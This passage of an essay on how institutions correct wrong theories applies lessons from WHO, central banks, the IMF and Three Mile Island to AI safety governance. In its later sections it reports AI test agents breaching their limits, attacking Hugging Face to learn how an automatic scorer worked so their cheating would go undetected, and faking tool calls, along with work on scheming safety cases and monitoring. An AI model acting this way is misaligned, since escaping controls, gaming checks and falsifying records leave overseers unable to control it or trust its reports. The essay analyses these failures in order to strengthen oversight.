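Morawska's group had a theory and decades of relevant research. Most of its members had secure posts, since WHO cannot dismiss a university professor, though some of the doctors worked for governments and could not join a media campaign. But they had no place in the group that advised WHO. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) reports that most of that group's members were hospital specialists in infectious disease. These advisers were reluctant to consider evidence other than clinical trials. In an article defending the droplet theory, they relied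 on infections within one family, negative air samples from a single hospital case, and one flight on which nobody caught the virus.

Three months of private persuasion failed, but WHO shifted slightly the day after the open letter made headlines. Two days later, WHO still maintained in a new scientific brief that no one had demonstrated infection through aerosols from ordinary talking and breathing.

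A nurses' union in Quebec asked for better masks in April 2020. After the province forbade those masks for most tasks, the union took the matter to a labor tribunal in July. The tribunal had the power to make the union's opponents defend their reasoning. It ruled for the nurses in March 2021 and criticized the health institute's experts for making false arguments. But the ruling took eight months, and 109 health professionals signed a letter disputing its science.

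Soumya Swaminathan, then WHO's chief scientist, later said that WHO should have called SARS-CoV-2 airborne much earlier. In an interview reprinted in Medical Brief's *WHO's chief scientist regrets delay in declaring SARS-CoV-2 airborne*, she explains that pandemic preparations had been based on influenza. The technical departments wrote the guidance, and nobody asked her to get involved. She advised her successor to step in early whenever evidence from another discipline challenged WHO's beliefs.

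WHO eventually included its critics in the work. Morawska joined a group it convened in November 2021 to settle the terminology, and Yuguo Li, who had helped write her group's account, co-chaired it. WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) abandoned the size cutoff and defined airborne transmission as inhaling infectious particles at any distance. Four major public health agencies agreed to the new terms. After four years of argument, WHO had changed its definition, but it wanted more research before changing its guidance on infection control.

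Much of this history comes from the dissenters and their allies. Greenhalgh and colleagues favor the airborne theory and acknowledge that some scientists still rejected it in 2021. WHO faced a worldwide shortage of protective equipment, and recommending better masks for everyone could have left hospitals without them. Nobody can calculate how many people an earlier change would have saved.

### Appointed critics and sincere ones

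An institution without dissenters can appoint one. A devil's advocate argues against the group's favored plan, whatever he really thinks of it.

Having a devil's advocate is better than having no opposition. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations and examined their assumptions more carefully than groups that sought consensus. Members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together, which may be why institutions so often prefer consensus.

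Sincere dissent seems to work even better than a devil's advocate. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues, compared a person who really disagreed with three kinds of devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of the three. In a related experiment, Nemeth's team found that a devil's advocate could even lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, found that real disagreement also did more than an appointed critic to stop groups from looking only for evidence that supported their own view.

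These exercises were short, and nobody's career was at stake. They measured how people thought and what they recommended, not whether an institution corrected a mistake over several years. But their results fit the history fairly well. Homer Jones and Morawska kept working on their objections for years because they believed them, and an appointed critic has less reason to look for new evidence once the meeting is over.

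AI companies use a form of appointed opposition called red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Red-teamers find real flaws, but their task is usually to break a particular safeguard, and they can do that well without asking whether the company is guarding against the right dangers.

### Dissent in and around AI bodies

AI companies and governments have several channels through which disagreement could reach them, and each meets the three needs differently:

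| Channel | Rival theory | Data of its own | Secure standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Sometimes | Yes, if companies give access | Partly: companies can end access |
| Companies testing each other's models | Seldom | Yes | Partly: either company can stop |
| Several national institutes | Possible, but most study similar dangers | Yes, with companies' consent | Against companies, but not against their own governments |
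| Whistleblower protection | No | Protects some people who have it | Yes, within legal limits |
| Doubts among company staff | Partly | Yes | Weak |

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's account of automated research, is the clearest example of an independent evaluator. It can publish an objection, and Anthropic cannot fire its staff. But it gets access only by invitation, and it shares much of Anthropic's view of the danger.

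Outside checks are also rarer in research than in companies' published assessments. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from 0 to about 28 percent. Navaie coded the papers alone. The count probably understates how much checking happens later, because a new paper can seldom cite a replication of itself. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations. Researchers in this field readily admit uncertainty, but outsiders seldom test their claims before publication.

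The choice of evaluators matters as much as their independence. WHO's advisers were highly qualified in infection control but lacked knowledge of physics and engineering. Anthropic's rule that outside reviewers must have experience of similar tests could likewise exclude an economist who thinks the main danger is a gradual loss of human influence.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. A rival has its own methods and a strong reason to look for faults, and the company being tested cannot discipline the rival's staff. But the two companies worry about many of the same hazards, so cross-testing is better at catching a badly run test than a danger both have overlooked. They also compete for the same customers, and each might go easy on the other to avoid a harsh review in return.

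National AI safety institutes most resemble the Reserve Banks. If one government loses interest in a danger, an institute elsewhere can keep studying it, as the St. Louis Reserve Bank kept studying monetarism while the Board in Washington ignored it. But the institutes are less protected than St. Louis was, because a minister can change an institute's mission or leadership more easily than the Board could overrule the St. Louis directors. Having separate institutes also helps only if their ideas differ, and several already share testing software, which could make their ideas more alike.

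Whistleblower laws protect people who already know of a problem. California's 2025 AI law covers employees who work on the risk of serious incidents at developers of the most advanced models. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting certain dangers to the authorities, and large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company. The protection applies if the employee reasonably believes that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who finds that a model can escape its controls may well qualify. A colleague who thinks the law's definition of catastrophe leaves out the main danger would be challenging the threat model itself, but she has less protection because the law defines what she can safely report.

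On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. The employees have better data than almost any outsider, and in this respect they are better placed than Snyder was. But most of them, like him, can only advise, and their employers can dismiss them.

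The staff also disagree about what is wrong. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, although Anthropic says this would not make a model safe. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Both companies are therefore taking the concern more seriously than Harrison took Snyder's. But if the staff cannot agree on why the models are hard to control, managers may answer each warning with another safeguard and leave the theory behind their tests unchanged.

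## Failure conditions, review dates and outside inquiries

Carl Snyder and Lidia Morawska both had to persuade people who were reluctant to listen. An institution depends less on such persuasion if it decides in advance what would count against its theory, when someone else will re-examine it, and who will investigate if something goes wrong.

### How safety cases record doubts

A failure condition is an observation, named in advance, that would require an institution to revise its theory. It would have stopped the Fed official in the earlier example from deciding, after a recovery, that he should have expected the recovery all along.

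The nearest thing to this in AI is the safety case. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and other industries have since adopted them. A safety case divides a main claim, such as "this model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk", into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Some also list "defeaters", specific doubts that would break a step in the argument if true. A defeater stays open until someone refutes it or changes the system to remove it.

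Small doubts about each part of a safety case can add up to a large doubt about the whole. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. If the parts are independent, a reader needs 99.3 percent confidence in each to be 95 percent confident in the whole fragment, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. With 95 percent confidence in each part, confidence in the fragment falls to about 70 percent. Barrett and colleagues found such probabilities hard to estimate. They also recommend that people from outside the company look for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

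Six outside reviewers examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Part of the argument was that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two counterexamples in which access to an important system and a failure of the ordinary checks were enough to cause damage without stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

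Both cases show that severe harm is possible without stealth, but they were accidents, and a model that repeatedly tried to do harm might still need stealth to avoid being stopped. The reviewers also point out that developers are working to give models some of the abilities that the safety case assumes they lack. The reviewers therefore want a safety case to state what observed behavior would invalidate it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) makes the more general point that arguments based on a model's lack of means are the most likely to weaken.

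The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's release. If it had not, defeating the argument would not have changed the decision. Defeaters can also go unresolved. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a sample safety case and leaves some of them open, with a warning that this does not mean the case will fail. That is reasonable in a research paper, but in a real safety case someone has to be responsible for resolving them.

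In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had treated it as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe. They had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified.

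### A failure condition for the belief that testing is safe

Suppose that in January 2026 an AI company had decided to write a failure condition for its assumption that testing is safe. It might have looked like this, with invented numbers:

| Element | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Claim | Apart from rare setup mistakes, agents stay within the limits their testers set, so tests do not endanger outsiders |
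| Gauge | Breaches of those limits in 1,000 randomly chosen test runs each month, which staff outside the test team count from network records |
| Prediction of the claim | About 1 breach a month |
| Prediction of the rival account | About 10 breaches a month, and more as agents improve |
| Trigger for review | 4 or more breaches in a month, or a single unauthorized contact with a real outside system |
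| Date | June 30, 2026, or before tests of a clearly more capable model, whichever comes first |
| Who decides | A panel appointed by the board, with nobody from the research division; the tests stop until it votes to resume them |

On the rival account, capable agents find ways around limits that earlier agents stayed within. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) similarly think that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Occasional breaches are possible under both accounts, so the trigger has to depend on how many occur.

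If breaches happen independently at an average of m a month, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly k of them:

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

If the claim is true, the monthly average is 1 and the probability of 4 or more is about 1.9 percent, so the count will set off an unnecessary review about once in four years. If the rival is true, the average is 10 and the probability is about 99 percent, so the count will almost certainly set off a review in the first month.

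A month with 4 or more breaches is about 52 times as likely under the rival as under the claim (0.99 / 0.019). Staff who began 90 percent confident in the claim (odds of 9 to 1) should then be about 15 percent confident (odds of 9 to 52). A month with 3 or fewer breaches favors the claim by a factor of about 95. Without a count of breaches, staff would have learned very little from a month with no known incident.

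The gauge uses network records because agents can tamper with accounts of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues estimate that more than 7 percent of the transcripts they studied from the Hugging Face incident contained faked tool calls, all of them apparently small experiments. The company would also have to count breaches with a common cause as one breach. The 1,200 agents that shared a message board were not independent, so counting each of them separately would make the Poisson formula useless.

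This condition would have stopped the tests in late May 2026, when OpenAI's staff saw the unauthorized internet access, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The panel would also have more authority than OpenAI's existing safety advisers. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

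But this condition is easy to write now. In January, a company that expected harm to come from its customers might have chosen to count the dangerous answers that got past its filters, and that number could have stayed low through July. A failure condition can reveal that a theory is wrong only if the people who write it have taken at least one rival account seriously enough to ask what that account predicts.

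### Triggers in practice

The Bank of England tried a numerical trigger in August 2013, when unemployment was 7.8 percent. It promised not to consider raising interest rates until unemployment fell to 7 percent, unless inflation or financial stability became a concern, and expected this to take about three years. Unemployment fell almost that far within six months. The trigger made the forecasting error impossible to overlook, and officials had to explain why so many people were finding jobs while output per worker stagnated. But in February 2014, before unemployment had reached 7 percent, the Bank replaced the trigger with a broader and vaguer set of measures and kept interest rates where they were.

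In August 2026, OpenAI acted on a trigger it had set in advance. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had committed to pausing development of any model that reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and that it paused when it judged that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach had made its new safeguards more urgent, but that they were not a direct reaction to it.

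This trigger was a capability threshold, not a failure condition. OpenAI's theory already held that a model with Astra's abilities would be dangerous, so reaching the threshold confirmed the theory. A failure condition would have been an event the theory ruled out, such as serious harm from a model rated below Critical. The Hugging Face breach was such an event, but the framework did not list it as a failure condition. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards began rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the risks were still theoretical.

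Companies also learn from failures they did not name in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that staff using a model built for very long tasks had seen failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access.

OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 come closer to a system of failure conditions. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that wrote a safety case must look for flaws in it and write an "objection report", which the team must answer. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a head of research can each veto the training run. The company must also have a plan to pause all affected training if a new discovery could invalidate the case.

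These rules are good as written, but OpenAI was still putting them into practice that autumn. The person who writes the objections works for the company and may be more like an appointed devil's advocate than a sincere dissenter. EU rules require companies to give reasons for going ahead with a release, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes, but a company can do this without saying what would have stopped the release.

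### Review by people who do not own the theory

Failure conditions work only for problems that someone anticipated. A scheduled review can catch other problems, because the institution has to re-examine its theory even if nothing seems wrong. Preferably, the reviewers' reputations should not depend on the answer.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to countries in trouble, has had such reviewers since 2001. Its Independent Evaluation Office reports to the IMF's board instead of its management and chooses its own subjects. In 2011 the office published a study of the IMF's work from 2004 to 2007, before the global financial crisis. The office found that the IMF had largely missed the danger and had praised American and British finance as a model for others. As late as spring 2007, the IMF's economists expected strong growth to continue.

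The evaluators blamed "groupthink", "intellectual capture" and a general belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a financial crisis. Staff were reluctant to challenge those countries' central banks, which had better data and many highly qualified economists. Some also thought that voicing contrary views would hurt their careers. The office recommended that the IMF reward candor, seek out dissent and connect its work on banks with its work on the wider economy.

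The IMF did change, though not only because of the 2011 report. In 2010, a few months before the report came out, it made regular checks of the financial system compulsory for 25 places with large financial sectors. In 2012 it widened its oversight to cover the effects of one country's policies on others. A 2019 evaluation found substantial improvement but uneven quality. The 2011 report's main weakness was that it came too late. The office could have studied the same assumptions in 2006, though there is no way to know whether anyone would have listened.

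In 2023, after British inflation had reached 11.1 percent against a target of 2 percent, the Bank of England's directors asked Ben Bernanke to review the Bank's forecasting. His report of April 2024 found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other forecasters had made similar mistakes. Staff used outdated software and a main model with serious shortcomings, and they often corrected the model's results by hand, which could hide its faults. Bernanke made twelve recommendations. The Bank began to modernize its systems, and by 2025 it was publishing alternative scenarios that showed what would happen if its main assumptions were wrong.

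Using scenarios is a useful change for an institution worried about lock-in, because officials have to work out what a rival account predicts. But the Bank had not asked Bernanke to judge whether it had set interest rates correctly. A reviewer asked that question might have examined the underlying theory of inflation sooner.

The Federal Reserve began scheduled reviews of its framework in 2019 and intends to hold one about every five years. The first review led to the 2020 framework, under which the Fed would aim for inflation moderately above 2 percent for some time after a period of low inflation, and would no longer treat high employment alone as a reason to raise rates. The second review removed both changes in 2025.

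The schedule therefore gave the Fed a routine occasion to withdraw a policy that had suited the low inflation of the 2010s. Fed officials consulted outside economists and the public, but they ran both reviews themselves and excluded the 2 percent target from both. The schedule was also slow, leaving the 2020 framework formally in place for about four years after inflation began to rise. A failure condition, such as six months of inflation above 4 percent, could have brought the second review forward.

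OpenAI formally reviews its Frontier Governance Framework at least once a year, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, but the people it names who can propose changes are its own executives. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law, which includes publishing a safety framework, so a company could pass every year with a framework built on the wrong threat model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left it to later research to decide when developers should update a safety case after release.

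### What the Three Mile Island inquiry changed

Before 1979, American nuclear regulators concentrated on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe and assumed that a reactor able to survive the largest break could also survive a smaller one. But a small leak develops slowly, which gives operators time to misunderstand it.

In 1975 a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that small leaks and routine disturbances contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than large breaks did. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary because critics thought it understated the uncertainty. But the same critics agreed that regulators should pay more attention to small leaks and human error.

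In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling water. But the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and they closed off the leak after about twenty minutes. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, warned his colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could damage the reactor core. He proposed new instructions for operators, but the company had not sent them out a year later.

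On March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. A control room light went out to show that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, and operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They judged how much cooling water there was from the level in one tank. Because the leak was at the top of that tank, the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators concluded that there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted. Like the New York banks' low borrowing in 1930, the tank reading was accurate but indicated the opposite of what people had learned to expect.

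Two weeks later President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Most of its members came from outside the nuclear industry, and it could compel witnesses to testify under oath. The Kemeny Commission reported in October that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but it traced those mistakes to poor training, confusing instructions, a badly designed control room and the failure to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse. It attributed these failings in turn to a belief among companies and regulators that nuclear plants were already safe enough.

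The regulator created an office to analyze mishaps at working plants. Its first director was Carlyle Michelson, an engineer who had written about the danger of small leaks before the accident. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares the lessons of one plant's mishaps with the others. Companies also trained operators on simulators that included small leaks. Carter did not accept the commission's proposal to replace the regulator's five commissioners with a single head.

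Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much less common over the next decade, although better equipment and commercial pressure also contributed. The new system had lapses too. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The regulator had allowed the plant to postpone the inspection that would have found the hole.

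### Reporting and investigating AI incidents

The nuclear industry's new offices could learn from minor mishaps because plants had to report them. Several laws now require something similar of AI companies, but they cover a narrower range of events:

| Rules | Main deadline for a report |
|---|---|
| California's law of 2025 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
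| New York's law, from 2027 | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

California mostly requires companies to report incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophe. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and happened during a test, though not one designed to provoke deception. A company could plausibly argue either way about whether it had to report such a case. A law meant to catch near misses like the one at Davis-Besse in 1977 would have to cover such cases clearly.

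Deadlines would not have helped before July 20, because OpenAI did not know until then that its own agents were responsible. In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed six more incidents and was introducing a process for reporting safety problems internally. Such a process could matter more than a legal deadline, since the first warnings in May and June had gone to staff who did not see their importance.

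A report also has to lead to an investigation. OpenAI brought in outsiders after the July breach, but on very different terms from those of the Kemeny Commission:

| | Kemeny Commission | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the investigators | The president | OpenAI |
| Time | About six months | Six days on site, between late July and mid-August |
| Access | Sworn testimony, with power to compel it | Data and interviews on request, but no access to the main model |
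| Subject | Causes of the accident, including the company's and regulator's conduct | The agents' behavior and reasoning between June 26 and July 13 |
| Control of the text | The commission | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |

OpenAI's terms excluded the questions most likely to reveal a wrong threat model: how the behavior had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether the planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the safeguards, and the company hired CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its main findings. But Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

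The outside investigation still corrected the public account. Many people had assumed the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they feared it would detect their cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents feared.

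They accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI to analyze the data, but no other payment. There was far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They also acknowledge that some of their decisions about the text were affected by the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their conclusions.

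The company's control over the scope of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* probably mattered more than its ability to remove parts of the report. A commenter in the online discussion objects that an investigation cannot be independent if the company can make such removals. That seems too strong, since the investigators state that the report marks any removal that was important to their conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes and suggested retraining models without parts of their training data to see which parts had produced the behavior.

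Companies have also begun to let outsiders inspect them before anything goes wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's visit to Anthropic in March 2026 uncovered several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its agents. The paper recommends that assessors work inside companies continuously, with the same access as comparable employees, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavorable findings. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board, and in the worst cases to the government.

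In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, including rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic's chief executive has also promised a continuing arrangement. Embedded assessments could become the most useful of the new safeguards, because assessors can notice things that no trigger covers. So far they depend on the companies' consent, and most of the evidence that they work comes from two short visits.

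### Gaming, ritual and redirection

People can game a trigger, particularly if reaching it means stopping their own work. In the worked example, testers might relabel some breaches as expected behavior. If they relabeled half, and the rival account were true, the average count would fall from 10 to 5, and the trigger would still go off in about 73 percent of months. If they relabeled four-fifths, it would go off in only 14 percent. Because heavy relabeling would usually keep the trigger from going off, people outside the test team should do the counting. Making the consequence a review instead of a punishment also helps, since staff then have less to fear from an honest count.

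A company can also change a trigger before having to act on it. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) gives the example of a promise that Anthropic weakened in February 2026. A company could make this harder by delaying any change to a trigger until after the next scheduled review and publishing an explanation. No law requires such a rule, and the company could also repeal it.

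Reviews can become a ritual, as the Nimrod's safety case did. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how organizations can keep human oversight in name while the overseers lose the time, evidence or authority to question anything. The paper argues for how such failures work but does not measure how common they are. A partial remedy is to require a public answer to each recommendation and to have someone check later what happened to it, as the IMF's evaluators did in 2019. Another is to count how often reviews change anything, because if ten annual reviews of a fast-moving technology have left a threat model unchanged, they were probably not thorough.

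The most serious objection is that an institution that revises its theory easily may also be easier for a minister or a company to redirect. Wallsten points out that the American government repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years. If the institute had held regular reviews of its mission, officials could have used one to drop the harms that no longer interested them and presented the change as learning.

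Failure conditions offer some protection against political pressure. If an institute had written down what evidence would persuade it to stop studying a hazard, it could show that no such evidence had appeared. A government could still order it to stop, but would have to admit that the reason was political.

Wallsten proposes an independent research institute with about fourteen scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. It would be located away from political capitals and funded by an endowment that its donors could not take back. Its scholars would study companies and governments, investigate incidents and assess whether safety frameworks constrain anyone. Nobody has built such an institute. If no one could redirect it, it could also hold on to a wrong theory of its own.

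The evidence for all three safeguards is thin and consists mostly of single cases. In most of them, the institution changed after a disaster that would have forced some change anyway. No one has compared similar institutions with and without failure conditions, or followed an AI company through several years of outside review. The nuclear industry's experience is the most encouraging, but its regulator could close a plant, whereas no AI safety institute can stop a company from training a model.
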